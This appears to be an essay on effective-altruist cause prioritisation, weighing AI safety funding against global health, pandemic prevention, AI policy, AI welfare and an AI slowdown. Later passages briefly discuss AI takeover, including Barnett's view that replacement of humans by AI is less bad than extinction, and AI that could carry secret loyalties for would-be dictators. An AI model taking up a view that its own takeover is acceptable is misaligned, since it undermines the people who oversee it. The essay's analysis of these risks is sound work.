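In the summer of 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists at Google's offices in California and came away worried, as he wrote in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The movement had begun mostly by fighting global poverty, but several people at the conference called poverty a "rounding error" compared with AI. He thought computer scientists had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was computer science research. When he asked about this, people commonly replied that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk from AI outweighed global poverty, according to an excerpt in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021).

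Matthews replied that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to MIRI might lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an expected 10³⁵ lives if 10⁵² were at stake, or it might lower the risk by only 10⁻⁶⁶ and save far less than one life. He did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to tell these possibilities apart.

Scott Alexander answered that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite then hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper blows over his face, reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second week in a row. Alexander roughly calculated the chance of all this as 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times higher than the figure Matthews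 had treated as a reasonable guess about a donation.

Alexander was right to correct the number. Donating $1,000 to GiveWell's charities saves between 0.2 and 0.3 lives, so with 10⁵² lives at stake, the same donation to MIRI needs to lower the risk by only about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ to do more good. But the calculation requires a net reduction. In 2010, a reader of GiveWell's blog asked what would happen if a charity that was trying to prevent the end of the world caused it instead. If a donation has one chance in a billion of preventing extinction and almost the same chance of causing it, the result depends on a difference that nobody can estimate. With so many lives at stake, whether the research raises or lowers the risk matters more than the size of the change.

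Saving a child from malaria might also affect humanity's long-term future. Karnofsky argued in 2010 that work on existential risk must be compared with everyday good works, which add to the resources and skills people can use against every later danger. Anyone who counts 10⁵² future people when valuing work on existential risk must also count them when valuing malaria prevention. A mosquito net presumably affects the distant future much less than good safety research does, but nobody knows how much less.

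MIRI rejected the argument from tiny probabilities. It replied to Matthews that it considered a catastrophe highly probable if nobody did anything to prevent one, and that it would work on something else if it thought the risk was very unlikely. In 2013 Yudkowsky had disowned "multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts" as an argument for work on existential risk. He wrote that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be some other project with a better chance.

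Part of the disagreement came from Bostrom's remark at the conference that people had a low probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews apparently took this to mean that a catastrophe was improbable. Bostrom later explained that he meant any one person in the audience had a low chance of saving the world, and compared the work to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

These two probabilities are far apart in the earlier illustrations. In the optimistic case, the risk is one in ten, but a $1,000 share of the $100 million has only one chance in 100 million of making the difference. In the pessimistic case, the risk is one in a hundred and the donation has one chance in 100 billion. These chances are small because the donation is small, and they differ by a factor of a thousand, far less than the factor of 10⁴⁹ between Matthews's figures.

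Beckstead made the same comparison with voting. In some American states, a single vote has roughly one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, yet voters are not victims of a mugging. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. This answers the charge of mugging, but it doesn't show that AI research is the best use of the money. A billionth of 8 billion people is eight lives, and GiveWell's charities save eight lives for $28,000 to $44,000. A committed donor gives much more than that in a lifetime, so if future generations aren't counted, donations to AI research would have to lower the risk by more than Beckstead's figure to be the better use of the money.

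Alexander wrote that the AI risk movement did not depend on the argument from tiny probabilities or use it very often. Yet Matthews heard it repeatedly at the conference, and GiveWell's 2011 post mentions numerous people who thought "any imaginable probability of success" was enough. Both accounts can be accurate if leading researchers were more careful than their supporters. Alexander did not strictly follow the arithmetic in his own giving. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities concerned with existential risk, and admitted that he couldn't justify this except as a way to preserve his sanity.

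### What the next dollar buys

Without the argument from vast numbers, the priority of friendly AI research depends on what additional money would achieve, which depends partly on how much others already spend. The field was tiny when Matthews wrote about it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists a $10 million donation by Elon Musk for grants to researchers, and two institutes with annual budgets of about $1 million each, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A few other organisations were just starting.

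By 2026 MIRI planned to spend $8 million a year, and a single donation to it from Moskovitz had matched what Musk had given to the whole field. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million within five months on a single call for technical safety research. AI companies also fund much of the work but generally do not publish the amounts, so any figure for total spending is a guess.

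If the value of an additional dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, growth from $12 million a year to, say, $200 million would cut that value to about a seventeenth. A donor who gave in 2015 because the field was neglected would now need to think the problem about 17 times as important, or the research 17 times as productive, to find giving equally attractive.

Growth in funding for AI safety may have made further donations somewhat less useful. But researchers can now experiment on real systems, and AI agents can test many ideas cheaply. Spending on capabilities has also grown enormously, so safety research may still be a small share of AI spending. And money spent on making a chatbot more polite does little to reduce the shortage of work on hidden faults. The growth in funding therefore weakens the general case for giving to AI safety more than the case for a particular neglected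 project.

Global health remains the benchmark for judging spending on AI research. Even a 25% chance that AI will soon kill everybody lowers the value of saving a child by at most a quarter, while estimates of the cost of saving a life through AI research vary a thousandfold.

**Pandemic prevention** has the advantage that people know a good deal about how to stop infections. They can stockpile masks, clean indoor air, look for new diseases in sewage and check orders for synthetic DNA, and these measures help against natural diseases as well as engineered ones. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would cause one eightieth as many deaths as extinction. If $100 million of such measures cut its probability from 10% to 9.9%, they would save an expected 100,000 lives at $1,000 each. If these invented but not extravagant numbers were right, preventing pandemics would beat both GiveWell's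 charities and the more pessimistic estimates for AI research. Donors who put preventing extinction above all other goals will care less about this, because most pandemics would not kill everyone.

**AI policy** addresses the same danger as technical research but can reach developers who would not choose to be careful. A law can make a company use a better test for deception that it would otherwise ignore. But lawmakers can require only tests that exist, and the next government can repeal their laws. Policy and technical research make each other more useful, so a donor should ask which is scarcer. Attendees at the 2026 summit evidently thought policy was, since they ranked it well above technical research.

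**Preventing people from using AI to seize power** was another cause those attendees wanted to expand. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. AI that can replace these people removes that check, and perfect obedience makes the problem worse. Making AI do what its controllers intend would therefore not be enough. Possible precautions include checking models for secret loyalties and preventing any single executive from giving them unsupervised orders.

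If this danger is only a fifth as important as misaligned AI but attracts a twentieth as much money, then on the earlier assumption about spending, the next dollar does four times as much good if spent on this danger. This advantage lasts until spending on the danger has quadrupled. The next donation can therefore do more good in a small field even if most of the total should go to the larger one.

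**The welfare of AI systems** is the most speculative of these causes. Nobody has a reliable way to find out whether AI systems can suffer, but if they can, companies may soon be running vast numbers of them with nobody considering their interests. The field is so small that a modest sum could fund a substantial part of it, and some precautions are cheap. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. But multiplying trillions of possible AI minds by a small chance that they can suffer has the same weakness as Bostrom's calculation. Protecting AI welfare could also conflict with safety research, because researchers confine AI systems, deceive them in tests and alter their goals.

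These comparisons are harder to apply to talent than to money. Alexander cites an estimate by the career advisers 80,000 Hours that a typical doctor provides about four years of healthy life annually by treating patients, but could provide 300 by donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary to effective charities. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of ten, the donations would still do more good. No estimate for AI research shows such a large advantage over the alternatives.

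A donor can move a dollar from malaria to AI in a minute, but a virologist may need years to become an AI researcher and may turn out to be mediocre at it. One of Alexander's readers objected that career advice of this kind ignores differences in aptitude, and Alexander agreed that it was meant for the average person. A tenfold difference in how productive someone would be in two fields can easily outweigh any difference between the causes that anyone can estimate with confidence. The claim that AI safety is the best use of talent is therefore more plausible for people who are already good at machine learning than for people in general.

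### Buying time

Technical researchers trying to get more done before very powerful AI arrives compete for the same donors as campaigners trying to delay its arrival. In July 2026 a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" argued for slower development. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and getting countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

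A successful slowdown could be worth a great deal of research. If 2,000 people work on AI safety at a cost of $300,000 a year each, delaying dangerous AI by a year gives them time for another 2,000 researcher-years of work, which would otherwise cost $600 million. A $60 million campaign with more than a 10% chance of achieving that delay would then be a better investment than paying for the research directly. The delay would also give governments a year to write laws.

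But the additional year may be less useful than an ordinary one, because researchers learn much of what they know from new systems, and a complete halt would leave them studying old ones. A pause would probably be most valuable once AI was capable enough to show the faults that matter but not yet capable enough to do irreparable damage, and nobody knows how to recognise that moment in advance.

If only the most careful companies slow down, others can catch up, and the careful ones lose some of their influence over what happens next. Amodei's proposal reflects this problem. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it gains little from slowing down alone, and evaluators don't delay anything unless somebody acts on their warnings. So a campaign's success depends on persuading competitors and governments together, which is much harder than persuading one chief executive. Support from several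 chief executives makes agreement more likely, but it may also leave less for the next donation to achieve.

### The cost of delay

None of the arguments above accounts for the harm of delay, and Matthew Barnett thinks that is a serious mistake. Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, supports faster AI development and still considers himself an effective altruist. Like Goertzel in 2010, he argues that if advanced AI is delayed, people will die whom it could have saved through medical progress. About 60 million people die every year, most of them from diseases of old age that medicine can do little about.

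Counting only people alive today, if AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, delaying it by a year is worthwhile only if that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, since 60 million is 0.75% of the world's 8 billion people. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, the threshold is about 0.4 points. Nobody has measured how much a year of preparation lowers the risk, so people who share Barnett's concern for the living can reasonably disagree about a pause.

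The usual reply is that extinction cannot be undone. People who pause can still build advanced AI later, with better information, but nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. The reply is strongest for people who care about future generations. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of that future, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. But death is also permanent for each person who dies while waiting for a cure, so irreversibility alone does not answer Barnett's argument about people alive now.

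Barnett also questions whether an AI takeover would destroy everything of value. He has compared the replacement of humans by AI to the replacement of one generation by the next, and thinks that AI minds could live valuable lives of their own. On that view, a takeover is much less bad than an asteroid impact that leaves no successors. But this gives little comfort to people who care whether they and their children survive, and it depends on the AIs being conscious, which nobody can yet establish.

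A slowdown would affect living people differently depending on their age. A purely self-interested 75-year-old with a 4% chance of dying in the next year would want a year's delay only if it lowered the risk of extinction by about four percentage points. An equally self-interested 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying should accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.
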